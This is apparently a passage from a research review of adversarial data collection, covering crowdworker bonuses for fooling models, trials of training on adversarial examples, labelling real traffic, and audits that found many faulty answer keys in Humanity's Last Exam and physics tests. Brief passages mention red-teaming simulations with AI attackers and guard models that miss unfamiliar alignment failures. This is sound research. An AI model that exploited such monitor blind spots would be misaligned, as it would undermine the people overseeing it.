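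Adversarial collection gets more expensive as models improve. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people fooled a weaker model with 8.8% of their questions. The rate later fell to 1.86%, which Bartolo and colleagues attribute mainly to a more robust model and stricter checking. At that rate, a contributor without suggestions worked for 81 minutes per success, which makes a small bonus hardly worth pursuing.

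Checking also matters more when the success rate is low. Suppose checkers accept every question that fools the model, but also wrongly accept 1% of those that don't. If 38% of questions fool the model, as in AdVQA, fewer than 2% of the accepted questions are mistakes. If only 1.86% do, mistakes make up more than a third. Without careful checking, most of the questions accepted as fooling a very strong model may be checkers' mistakes.

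### Feedback from experts and other contributors

People can also learn to write harder questions from other people, without a model in the loop. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested this on Mechanical Turk. Contributors read a passage and wrote two four-option multiple-choice questions about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four protocols and collected about 1,500 questions with each.

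The baseline group received only the instructions. A second group also had to explain, in one to three sentences, how to find the answer and what made the question difficult. The other two groups trained by taking two quizzes on what makes a question clear, difficult and creative, writing practice questions, and then completing three small rounds of writing. After each round, they received scores for difficulty and creativity, a list of their best and worst questions, and a bonus of $5 to $10 if they qualified for the next round. In one of these groups, three experts graded the questions. In the other, experts graded only the first round, and the best contributors graded the later ones.

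The researchers then measured how much more accurate people were than two language models on the finished questions. The gaps below are in percentage points and cover only questions on which everyone who checked the answer agreed.

| Protocol | Cost per question | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | $1.75 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Written explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
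| Training, graded mostly by contributors | $5.00 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Training, graded by experts | $3.76 | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. It also cost less than feedback from contributors, who were paid for every question they graded. Including the experts' time raises the cost from $1.75 to $4.23 per question, which is still lower. Most of the increase is for training, after which each question costs $1.75 again, so the average cost per question falls as the collection grows.

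Contributors were poor graders. Their agreement was 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the group with mixed grading, the questions became harder mainly after the first round, the only one that experts had graded.

Written explanations failed because contributors could meet the requirement without thinking about the question. In a sample of 100, about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, and nearly all of these were trivial, such as a remark that the question needed good and deep knowledge. Nangia and colleagues paid 50 cents more per pair of questions for the explanations but did not make payment depend on their content, so contributors could earn the extra money by pasting the same sentence each time. The other explanations were generally much better, and the researchers leave open whether requiring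 explanations would work if developers screened out people who write trivial ones.

The trial can't show how much of the experts' success came from their feedback, because each round also kept only the better writers. Only 20% of the people who finished the tutorial reached the final collection, while the baseline questions came from everyone who chose to take part. If most of the success came from selection, the airline could test contributors and keep the best fifth instead of writing them feedback.

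The advantage of expert feedback also depends on which questions the researchers counted. Across all the questions that ten people checked, people outscored RoBERTa by 12.2 points on the expert-graded questions and 8.7 on the baseline ones, but they outscored UnifiedQA by 3.0 and 3.3 points, respectively. People also made more mistakes on the expert-graded questions, so some of those questions were harder for everyone or had no clear answer. Counting only questions with unanimous answers removes many ambiguous ones, but leaves just 271 expert-graded questions and 340 from the baseline.

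Trained contributors put much of their effort into the answer options. With expert feedback, the options averaged 9.1 words, compared with 3.7 at baseline, and the wrong ones were harder to dismiss. The questions were not always more original. About 15% were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% at baseline. A writer can reuse a question like that for any passage and spend the time on misleading options. The expert-graded questions still had fewer artifacts. A RoBERTa model that saw only the passage and the options answered 70% of the baseline questions correctly but only 52% of the expert-graded ones, where guessing would give 25%.

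Asking people for particular kinds of question may produce harder questions than training them to make any question hard. Two older datasets were more difficult for models than any of the trial's four collections. The makers of one required nine specific types of question for each passage, and the makers of the other encouraged questions about causes and everyday reasoning. However, their passages also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference. Harder questions were also not clearly better for training models, at least with datasets this small.

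### Paying for the gap between people and models

A bonus for wrong answers pays as much for a six-leg rebooking that defeats human agents as for a cello question that any agent could answer. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, developed a score that favours questions like the one about the cello, and used it to reward the writers of a new set of questions. The score is

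score = (h − m)/(1 + d) × (1 + k)

Here h is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly, m is the chance that a strong model does, d is how much the chance of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people, and k, between 0 and 1, is how well the question separates strong answerers from weak ones.

Suppose skilled agents answer the cello question correctly 90% of the time and models 50% of the time. For the rebooking, the rates are 50% and 45%. If d is 0.1 and k is 0.9 for both, the cello question scores 0.69 and the rebooking 0.09. Dividing by 1 + d lowers the score of ambiguous questions like "What is a capital of Georgia?", which one expert may take to be about the American state and another about the country.

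The writers' questions scored 0.31 on average, compared with 0.13 for an earlier set that people had also written to fool a model. Two other sets had negative scores, meaning that models did better on them than people. Sung and colleagues also tracked the scores from 2020 to 2024 and found that the older sets had lost much of their difficulty as models improved. A developer who pays for questions that cause errors is therefore buying data that goes out of date, although a question that no longer fools a new model may still be a useful example of a rare request.

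The drawback of this rule is that contributors must wait for a result, as they did in the first version of Beat the Machine. A form can show immediately that a model has failed, but h and d require several people to answer the question first. A compromise would be to show the model's answer immediately and pay most of the bonus later.

There is less evidence on payment from studies with current chatbots, because these studies usually choose one bonus rather than compare several. *ChatBench* (2025), which measured how well people answer questions with a chatbot's help, is a partial exception. One pilot paid only the basic $5, and a later one added ten cents for each correct answer. Conversations were slightly longer with the bonus, but the two pilots were not a randomized comparison, and ten cents is a weak incentive.

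*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) used a much larger bonus, of up to $16.50 on top of a guaranteed $15. The 297 participants each edited three scientific abstracts, and the bonus depended on reviewers' decisions about one of them, picked at random by computer. Participants didn't know which abstract would count, so they had a reason to work on all three. The airline could use the same rule to avoid sending every message to an expensive expert, as long as contributors submit their whole batch before the draw.

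*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* describes simulations that used AI agents in place of human testers. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. People may respond differently to the instructions, particularly if they are paid for each successful attack.

*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing such payments, advises researchers to decide which behaviour they want to encourage and then test the bonus in a pilot. A pilot matters more now that contributors can ask another chatbot for questions likely to fool the airline's assistant, which may be the easiest way to earn the bonus. The airline could offer its bonus for one afternoon, read the questions contributors submit, and change the rule before spending the rest of the budget.

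## Trials of whether collected examples make models more reliable

Suppose the airline's pilot project produces 10,000 messages that its assistant answered wrongly, each with a correct reply. Training on them will probably help the assistant with similar messages. The airline also wants the training to help with unfamiliar messages that nobody wrote to fool a model, such as a beekeeper's question about carrying a queen bee. It has to consider what other data it could have bought, since 10,000 ordinary messages might have improved the assistant just as much.

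In a fair trial, researchers train one copy of a model on adversarial data and another on an equal amount of standard data, then test both on inputs from a third source. A test drawn from either collection would favour the copy trained on it.

### One round of adversarial questions

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports one such trial with 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned workers to try to fool BERT, to try to fool ELECTRA (a model of similar size), or to write questions without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned 75 cents per passage for writing five questions and marking the answers in the text. Those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question that succeeded,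 so fooling it with all five doubled their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

The researchers matched the training sets passage by passage. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those three went into a "model-fooling" set. Three questions chosen at random from the same five went into a "random adversarial" set, and three of the standard group's questions about that passage went into a "standard" set. Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA, then trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on every set, ten times each.

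The researchers tested the models on three adversarial datasets from an earlier study and on 12 outside datasets covering subjects such as news, biomedicine and school textbooks. The table shows the percentage of questions RoBERTa answered exactly right on some of these tests after training on the three sets collected with BERT.

| Test | Model-fooling | Random adversarial | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
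| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| TextbookQA (school textbooks) | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

Training on model-fooling questions instead of standard ones raised RoBERTa's score on the three adversarial tests by about 6 to 10 points, but lowered it on 11 of the 12 outside datasets. The exception was DROP, which was also collected adversarially. The same change lowered BERT's score on all 12, often by more than 10 points.

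These losses probably arose partly because contributors stopped asking some kinds of questions. In samples of equal size, 148 standard questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the model-fooling ones. BERT seems to have been good at dates, so contributors who wanted the bonus soon learned to ask about other things. A model trained only on their questions therefore gets little training on dates, which other people do ask about. Wrongly marked answers may also have contributed. Checkers saw only about a fifth of the questions, and when a contributor marks the wrong answer, a model that gives the right one appears to have been fooled, so these mistakes would end up mostly in the model-fooling set.

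The random adversarial questions gave better results than the model-fooling ones on all 12 outside datasets, for all three models, even though many of the random ones had also fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that asking people to fool a model may matter more than whether they succeed. If so, an airline that pays for successes should still keep the failures, which a difficulty filter would throw away.

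The researchers also tried adding the new questions to existing data, as developers usually do. For a BERT model trained on 23,100 standard questions, adding the adversarial questions raised scores on ten of the 12 outside datasets. RoBERTa, trained on the same standard questions, did much better on the outside datasets before anything was added, but adding the adversarial questions lowered its scores on ten of them. Adding more standard questions instead of adversarial ones raised RoBERTa's scores on eight. Some of these changes are small, but they give little reason to expect that adversarial questions would help a stronger model more.

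### Twenty rounds

One round of collection might understate the value of adversarial data. Once a model has learned from the first batch of its mistakes, contributors have to find new ones, and after many rounds their examples might cover most of what the task requires. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To afford so many rounds, they used only ten paragraphs, from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Contributors wrote sentences that either followed from a paragraph or did not.

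Separate groups of contributors worked with no model, with a fixed model, or with a model that the researchers retrained after each round on everything its group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round and about 11,000 in total, of which roughly 7,000 passed checks by three to five other people. In the two groups with a model, contributors earned a bonus only for sentences that fooled the model and passed those checks.

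For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs without a model in the loop. They aimed to make the sentences challenging and varied. People judged 93.2% of them correctly.

Standard data gave the most accurate model only for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated-model group was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. The accuracy of the model trained on data from the fixed-model group was between the two. The updated-model examples cost about twice as much each, but the researchers still considered them better value because accuracy with standard data soon levelled off.

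The updated-model sentences were longer and more varied, and they had fewer annotation artifacts. A model that saw only the sentences, without the paragraphs, guessed the right label for 75.4% of the standard sentences and 69.7% of the updated-model ones. Training on updated-model data also helped ALBERT, a model with a different design from the one contributors had been trying to fool, though the advantage was smaller. ALBERT scored 85.8% after training on updated-model data and 83.1% after training on standard data.

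### How far the two trials agree

The number of rounds explains some of the difference between the trials. If Wallace and colleagues had stopped after four rounds, they too would have recommended standard data. Quantity alone can't explain the difference, because Kaushik and colleagues trained on more examples in total. But they had only about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 sentences per paragraph. When people write that many sentences about one paragraph, they run out of obvious ones, and a model in the loop gives them a reason to look for others.

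Retraining the model between rounds also helped, but data collected with a fixed model still beat standard data. The trials also differed in their starting models. Wallace and colleagues used one that had already been trained for the task on three large datasets. Those datasets contained plenty of ordinary examples, so adding a collection of mostly odd ones did less harm. In the main comparison by Kaushik and colleagues, the new questions were the only question-answering data the models received. The tasks differed as well, and nobody has repeated either trial with the other's task.

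The trials differ most in their tests. Wallace and colleagues wrote new sentences about paragraphs that the model had already studied, whereas the other trial used 12 outside datasets with their own passages and kinds of question. When Wallace and colleagues also tried two outside datasets, the models trained on the three collections all did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from. The trials therefore disagree less than their main results suggest, since on unfamiliar material adversarial data made models worse in one and made no difference in the other.

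An airline that can name ten subjects on which its model needs to be reliable, such as musical instruments and assistance animals, has good reason to run many adversarial rounds on them. Neither trial suggests that this would help the model with questions on other subjects, such as the beekeeper's.

### Offensive messages

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) had already reported gains on adversarial tests and losses elsewhere. Its trial updated a classifier over three rounds, in which contributors tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. The first classifier had learned from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. After each round, the researchers trained a new one on the messages that had got past its predecessors. They collected 1,000 such messages in each round, and another 3,000 from contributors who simply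 wrote something offensive.

Contributors could earn up to five points for fooling the classifiers, with two tries at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third as the classifiers became harder to fool. The adversarial messages contained profanity less often than the standard ones (1% to 3%, compared with about 18%) and relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

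The table shows how well the classifiers detected offensive messages after three rounds. The score, out of 100, combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Test | Trained on standard messages | Trained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial messages | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Standard messages | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 82.1 | 78.0 |

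The original classifier had scored 83.3 on the Wikipedia comments, so both kinds of new data made its performance on them slightly worse. After adversarial training, it caught 86% of the offensive comments, up from 82%, but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%. A likely reason is that contributors wrote only offensive messages, while the safe examples came from an existing collection of friendly small talk. The classifier was therefore trained on many subtle insults but few harmless messages that resembled them. The airline could avoid this kind of problem by asking for pairs of similar messages, such as one about a cello that needs its own seat and one about a violin that doesn't.

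Three rounds of attacks had improved the classifier against single messages. Dinan and colleagues then asked contributors to continue an existing conversation, and the contributors' average score against the most robust classifier rose again, from 1.6 to 2.89. One of them answered a person who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is rude only as a reply. The classifier saw only the last message, so training on more single messages could not have prepared it for such replies. A new version that received the whole conversation scored 66.4 on them, compared with 59.0 for a version that saw only the last message.

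### Labelling real traffic

The airline already has realistic messages in its chat log, available for free. People could choose the right reply for a few hundred of these instead of inventing new messages. This would provide answered examples from the new distribution, which the impossibility theorems showed a learner may need. It would also avoid distortions from bonuses and instructions, because customers write to get help. The airline would still have to decide which messages are worth a person's time.

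Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024), in *AHA*, propose a rule for a stream that mixes three kinds of input: familiar ones, familiar categories in an unfamiliar form (a covariate shift), and inputs from categories the model has never learned. At the airline, these might be typed questions about bags, dictated questions about bags, and requests to charter a whole plane. The assistant should answer the dictated questions and pass the charter requests to a person. The rule works as follows:

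1. Score every unlabelled input by how unfamiliar it seems to the model, and sort the inputs by score. Known categories will be more common at the low end and new categories at the high end.
2. Spend half the labelling budget on finding the score at which the two are equally common. A person labels an input picked at random from the range where that point could lie, the program narrows the range, and they repeat this.
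3. Spend the other half on the inputs closest to that point, with equal numbers from each side.
4. Retrain the classifier on the newly labelled examples of known categories, and train a detector to recognise the new categories.

With a budget of 1,000 labels, the search uses 500, and 250 go to each side of the point it finds. That point is useful because the model's scores are least informative there. If the scores cannot separate dictated questions about bags from charter requests, a person's answer corrects the model about half the time.

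Bai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, use a different rule:

1. For each unlabelled input, treat the model's own guess as correct and calculate how training on it would change the model's numbers.
2. Subtract the average change that the old training examples would cause.
3. Find the direction in which the remaining changes are largest overall.
4. Have people label the inputs whose changes go farthest in that direction.

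Both papers tested their rules on small photographs in ten categories, such as ships and cats. In the main tests, 40% of the pictures in the stream were ordinary photographs from those categories, 50% were photographs from the same categories with added visual noise, and 10% showed something outside those categories. The table gives results for a stream in which that last group showed textures. Its last column gives the share of texture pictures that the detector classified as familiar when it was set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures.

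| Method | Accuracy on noisy photographs | New kinds let through |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, no human labels | 85.6% | 37.2% |
| 1,000 labels, chosen at random | 89.2% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 labels, 2024 rule | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 labels, 2025 rule | 90.3% | 4.9% |

Across five such streams, the 2024 rule raised average accuracy on noisy photographs from about 85% to 90% and cut the share of pictures of new kinds that were let through from 19.3% to 3.5%. The 2025 paper reports similar average gains of 5.8 and 15.2 percentage points. But most of the benefit came from having people label any pictures at all, since labels for randomly chosen pictures produced about three quarters of the 2024 rule's accuracy gain and nearly nine tenths of its improvement in detection.

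Random choice does well here because 60% of the stream is out of distribution. A thousand random labels would include about 500 noisy photographs and 100 pictures of something new, whereas at the airline they would include hardly any messages about instruments. A good selection rule should be much more valuable for examples that rare, but neither paper's main tests include any. The streams in both papers also come from standard image collections, so the "traffic" is simulated.

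The best rule for choosing which inputs to label seems to depend on how many of them are new kinds. With 100 labels and 10% new kinds, Bai, Du and colleagues got their best results by labelling the highest-scoring inputs, which were 57 noisy photographs and 43 pictures of something new. In a stream with 30% new kinds, Bai, Zhang and Nowak found that 413 of the 500 highest-scoring inputs were new kinds, which left few noisy photographs to learn from. Their rule produced a better balance, and it led by 5.3 points in accuracy with 100 labels but by only 0.6 with 2,000. The papers also used different scores, which may partly explain why different rules did best.

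Google has applied a similar approach to detecting unsafe advertisements, described in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025). A language model first labels a large pool of examples, and a program finds groups of similar examples that the model labeled inconsistently. Experts then judge only those examples, and the cycle repeats with the retrained model. According to thenote.app's summary of the work, Google cut one training set from 100,000 examples to under 500 while the model's agreement with experts improved by up to 65%. Safety policies also change often, according to the summary, and each change means retraining. An airline with a new baggage rule could replace 500 labels more easily than 100,000.

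Labelling traffic cannot supply a message that no customer has sent yet. A rule that selects unusual inputs or those the model classifies with low confidence will also tend to miss unknown unknowns, which the model gets wrong with high confidence. The airline might therefore use its log for the kinds of request it already receives, and pay contributors to look for others.

### Evidence from large language models

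The models in the trials by Kaushik, Wallace, Dinan and their colleagues had at most a few hundred million parameters, and the image classifiers were smaller. All are far weaker than current language models, which may respond differently to extra examples. The more recent studies below use larger models but test only parts of the question. None of them has people write examples both with and without a model in the loop and then compares the results of training on each.

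*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) tested whether hard examples are better for training than ordinary ones. It used reinforcement learning to train models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on a tenth of an existing set of school mathematics problems, chosen by how often the model had failed them beforehand. On new problems from the same set, training on the hardest tenth raised the accuracy of three models by 34 to 39 percentage points, while training on the easiest tenth raised it by 3 to 15. A random tenth did nearly as well as the hardest, with gains of 29 to 36 points.

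Training on easy problems helped so little because this form of reinforcement learning depends on differences between attempts at the same problem. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them. A question the model always gets wrong may therefore be as useless for this kind of training as one it always gets right, and the airline would do better to collect questions that the assistant sometimes gets right.

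Pikus and colleagues also conclude that training on hard examples improves performance on out-of-distribution problems, but their evidence is very weak. Their out-of-distribution test had 15 competition problems. With eight attempts at each, the model trained on hard examples solved six and the original model solved five. The test also used harder mathematics rather than an unfamiliar subject, so even a clear gain would be little evidence that such training helps with rare requests.

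Work on safety training gives mixed results. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that training Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B on adversarial prompts written by another model also made it safer against other adversarial prompts, but reduced its helpfulness by 0.5%. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that such training usually generalises badly because a small fixed dataset cannot cover the variety of ordinary language.

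More varied data helped robots, but *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that it did not reliably help guard models, which read conversations and flag misbehaviour, to catch types of failure absent from their training. Some types became easier to catch, while others stayed the same or became harder. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) warns that when a model is trained on general data and tested on a specific task left out of that data, buying more examples often makes performance worse before it gets better, or better before it gets worse. A developer therefore cannot safely predict the effect of 10,000 examples from a trial with 1,000.

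These results agree with the older trials that it is much easier to improve models on inputs like those collected than on other unfamiliar inputs. They are too indirect to show whether adversarial writing still has the drawbacks that Kaushik and colleagues measured.

Developers can also let a model look up collected examples instead of training it on them. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches on tasks in simulated environments, using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Models fine-tuned on easy tasks did better on those tasks, but their performance fell sharply on hard tasks they had not been trained on. On the hard tasks, they did worse in most cases than models that had no extra training but could look up records of relevant earlier attempts. The paper recommends combining the methods by including such records in the model's input during fine-tuning, so that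 it learns to use them. The airline's assistant could search a file of unusual requests and good replies whenever a strange message arrives. Staff could add the beekeeper's question to that file the same afternoon, and correct the reply if the rule for bees changed.

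## Audits of tests written to be beyond current models

The airline could also hold back its hardest messages and use them as a test. Developers of large language models urgently need hard tests, because the best models now answer more than 90% of the questions on many older ones correctly. Several groups have therefore asked experts for questions that current models get wrong. The best known of these tests is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 academic questions. People who later checked HLE and similar tests found that many of the models' apparent failures came from mistakes in the questions, the answer keys or the grading.

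### How experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, ran the Humanity's Last Exam project. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented the first version of the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes the finished test. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

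The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. A question was eligible only if the models answered it incorrectly, but the prize depended on how good the organisers thought it was, so contributors had less reason to submit the first question they found that a model got wrong.

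Each question needed a short answer that a program could grade and a detailed solution. The organisers excluded matters of opinion and questions that a quick web search could answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. This question is probably out of distribution for most models, since very few texts mention the bone, but someone with the right anatomy paper could answer it at once. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, and many of those problems are probably hard rather than unfamiliar.

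Before contributors submitted a question, the website tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without an image were also tested on two other OpenAI models. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

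| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to fool the models | More than 70,000 | |
| Questions that fooled them and went to reviewers | About 13,000 | 19% |
| Candidates after expert review | About 6,000 | 46% |
| Final public test | 2,500 | 42% |

The organisers also kept a private set of questions. All the reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, one to three of them graded each question and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. Reviewers had to judge whether a question followed the guidelines, but they did not have to verify the full solution, because checking thousands of solutions in over a hundred subjects would have taken an enormous amount of specialists' time. Many answers therefore depended largely on one contributor being right.

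The first public version of *Humanity's Last Exam* had 2,700 questions, according to Scale Labs' results page for the test. The organisers then ran a bug bounty, in which outsiders reported errors, and removed the questions with confirmed mistakes. They also looked for questions that a model got right with a search engine but wrong without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. They replaced some of these with questions from a reserve and finalised the test at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

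The models used in the filter still got a few of the final questions right, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.0% for o1. Their answers vary between attempts, so a question that a model gets right one time in five will usually pass a filter that gives the model one attempt. DeepSeek's R1, which was not part of the filter, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, hardly more than o1. By contrast, in AdVQA, an adversarial set of questions about pictures, a second copy of the target model scored much higher than the copy that contributors were trying to fool. Requiring several models to fail each HLE question probably removed most of the questions that exploited one model's quirks.

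### How a difficulty filter concentrates mistakes

A difficulty filter, like a bonus for fooling a model, favours questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The filter would reject such a question only if a model made the same mistake as the contributor.

In an invented example, contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key. Models fail 95% of those 50 and 15% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps only the questions that models fail, which on average are 47.5 flawed questions and 142.5 sound ones, so the flawed share rises from 5% to 25%. If stronger models fail only 5% of the sound questions, the filter keeps 47.5 of each, and half the test is flawed.

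In general,

flawed share after filtering = f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

where f is the flawed share before filtering, a is the share of flawed questions that models fail, and b is the share of sound questions that they fail. The filter multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound questions by a/b, which is about 6 in the first case and 19 in the second. As models improve, b falls while a stays close to 100%. Contributors who are exactly as careful as they were a year ago will therefore produce a worse test.

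Reviewing questions after the filter helps, but the review has to become stricter as models improve. If reviewers catch 80% of the flawed questions and never reject a sound one, about 6% of the remaining questions are flawed in the first case and 17% in the second. Checking after the filter is also better value than checking before it, because the money for one check on each of the 1,000 original questions would pay for five checks on each of the 190 that pass.

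HLE's filter passed about 19% of attempts, the same share as in the first case. But nobody knows how many of the attempts had wrong answers, and contributors could revise a question and try again, so the 19% figure doesn't show that a quarter of the questions that passed were flawed.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Before releasing the test, the organisers had students from leading American universities fully solve 200 of the questions. They removed or revised questions with problems like those the students found, then repeated the exercise with another 200. From this they estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public set.

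Other estimates were higher. FutureHouse, a research organisation, concluded in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, described in the *Nature* paper, put the figure at about 18%, though it would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as flawed. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Experts can be wrong too, so an audit with a single reviewer is likely to report too many errors.

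The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba and covered the problem, final answer and worked solution of all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each part, and several strong models attempted each question eight times to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Internal experts then decided whether the question could be kept unchanged. If it was faulty but repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, and another expert chose one or combined them. The auditors kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

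Nearly three quarters of the questions were repaired or left uncertain, but not all of them had wrong answers. Some of the repaired questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. The uncertain group also includes questions that the team was not equipped to settle. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check an answer most reliably.

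The effect on scores is a better guide to how many faults mattered. Zhai and colleagues reported that, after their revisions, models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the whole test and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose problem or answer had been changed. The table gives results for four of the models on questions without images.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
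|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

On average, these models gained about 33 points on the changed questions and about 9 points on the whole test. If their scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about a quarter of the test.

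The corrections did not change the order of the seven models with published scores, except to separate two that had tied. The original version was therefore a fair way to rank models, but it made all of them look further from expert level than they were.

The wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident. The *Nature* paper reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, but some of those answers were presumably right. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. An error of 28 is still large, so the wrong keys explain only part of the overconfidence.

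In each of the five fields that the team repaired, most faulty answers were incorrect rather than vague or incomplete. One contributor wrote a question about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The contributor had answered "less than 1", because a chip can round numbers slightly differently in the two jobs. The question was about theory, however, and the auditors changed the answer to exactly 1, which is the mathematical result.

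The main weakness of *HLE-Verified* is that models helped find the faults and suggest the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they sometimes accepted a model's wrong answer, scores would rise because the answer key now contained the model's error. Looking for disagreement between models and the key also tends to miss wrong answers in the key that the models happen to match. The true gain could therefore be somewhat smaller than the reported one.

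### Re-grading physics tests

In September 2026, a team made up mostly of physicists at Yale University audited six physics tests, including the physics part of HLE (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). For four of the tests, they collected 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. Reviewers attributed 143 of these failures to a faulty question or answer key, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model.

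Most of the grader errors came from two tests that used fixed rules to compare answers. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the program gave the model no credit. One faulty question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector and offered three times to choose from, without giving a speed or a distance. The model replied that the question didn't give enough information to tell, and the grader marked this wrong.

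HLE has 202 physics questions without images. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 98 of them in all five attempts, and the reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to the test, four to the grader and eight to the model. In one question about the angles between stars, the contributor did the algebra correctly but made an arithmetic error in the last line.

GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the second figure covers only the 116 questions left after the researchers removed the 86 that reviewers had judged flawed. Removing questions that a model has failed five times will raise its score whether or not they are flawed. The model had averaged about 95 right answers out of 202. If all of those had been among the remaining 116 questions, removing the other 86 would by itself have raised the score to 82%. The reliability of the new score therefore depends on whether the reviewers judged the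 questions correctly.

Most of those verdicts seem trustworthy, because the reviewers were physics doctoral students and in many cases found that the model's solution was correct and the key was wrong. However, they also had an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Nobody audited the 104 HLE questions on which the model's answer matched the key, and some of those keys may also be wrong.

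Ansari and colleagues audited CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. They found specialists for 56 of the problems and had them review all 56, including those GPT-5.6 Sol had not failed. The official answers are secret, so the specialists worked out their own. The model's published score was 32.3%. Judged by the specialists' answers, it scored 82.6% on the 56 problems before any were changed or dropped, so the higher score does not depend on removing the model's failures. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set. The specialists then repaired 19 problems and dropped two, and the score rose to 87.5%.

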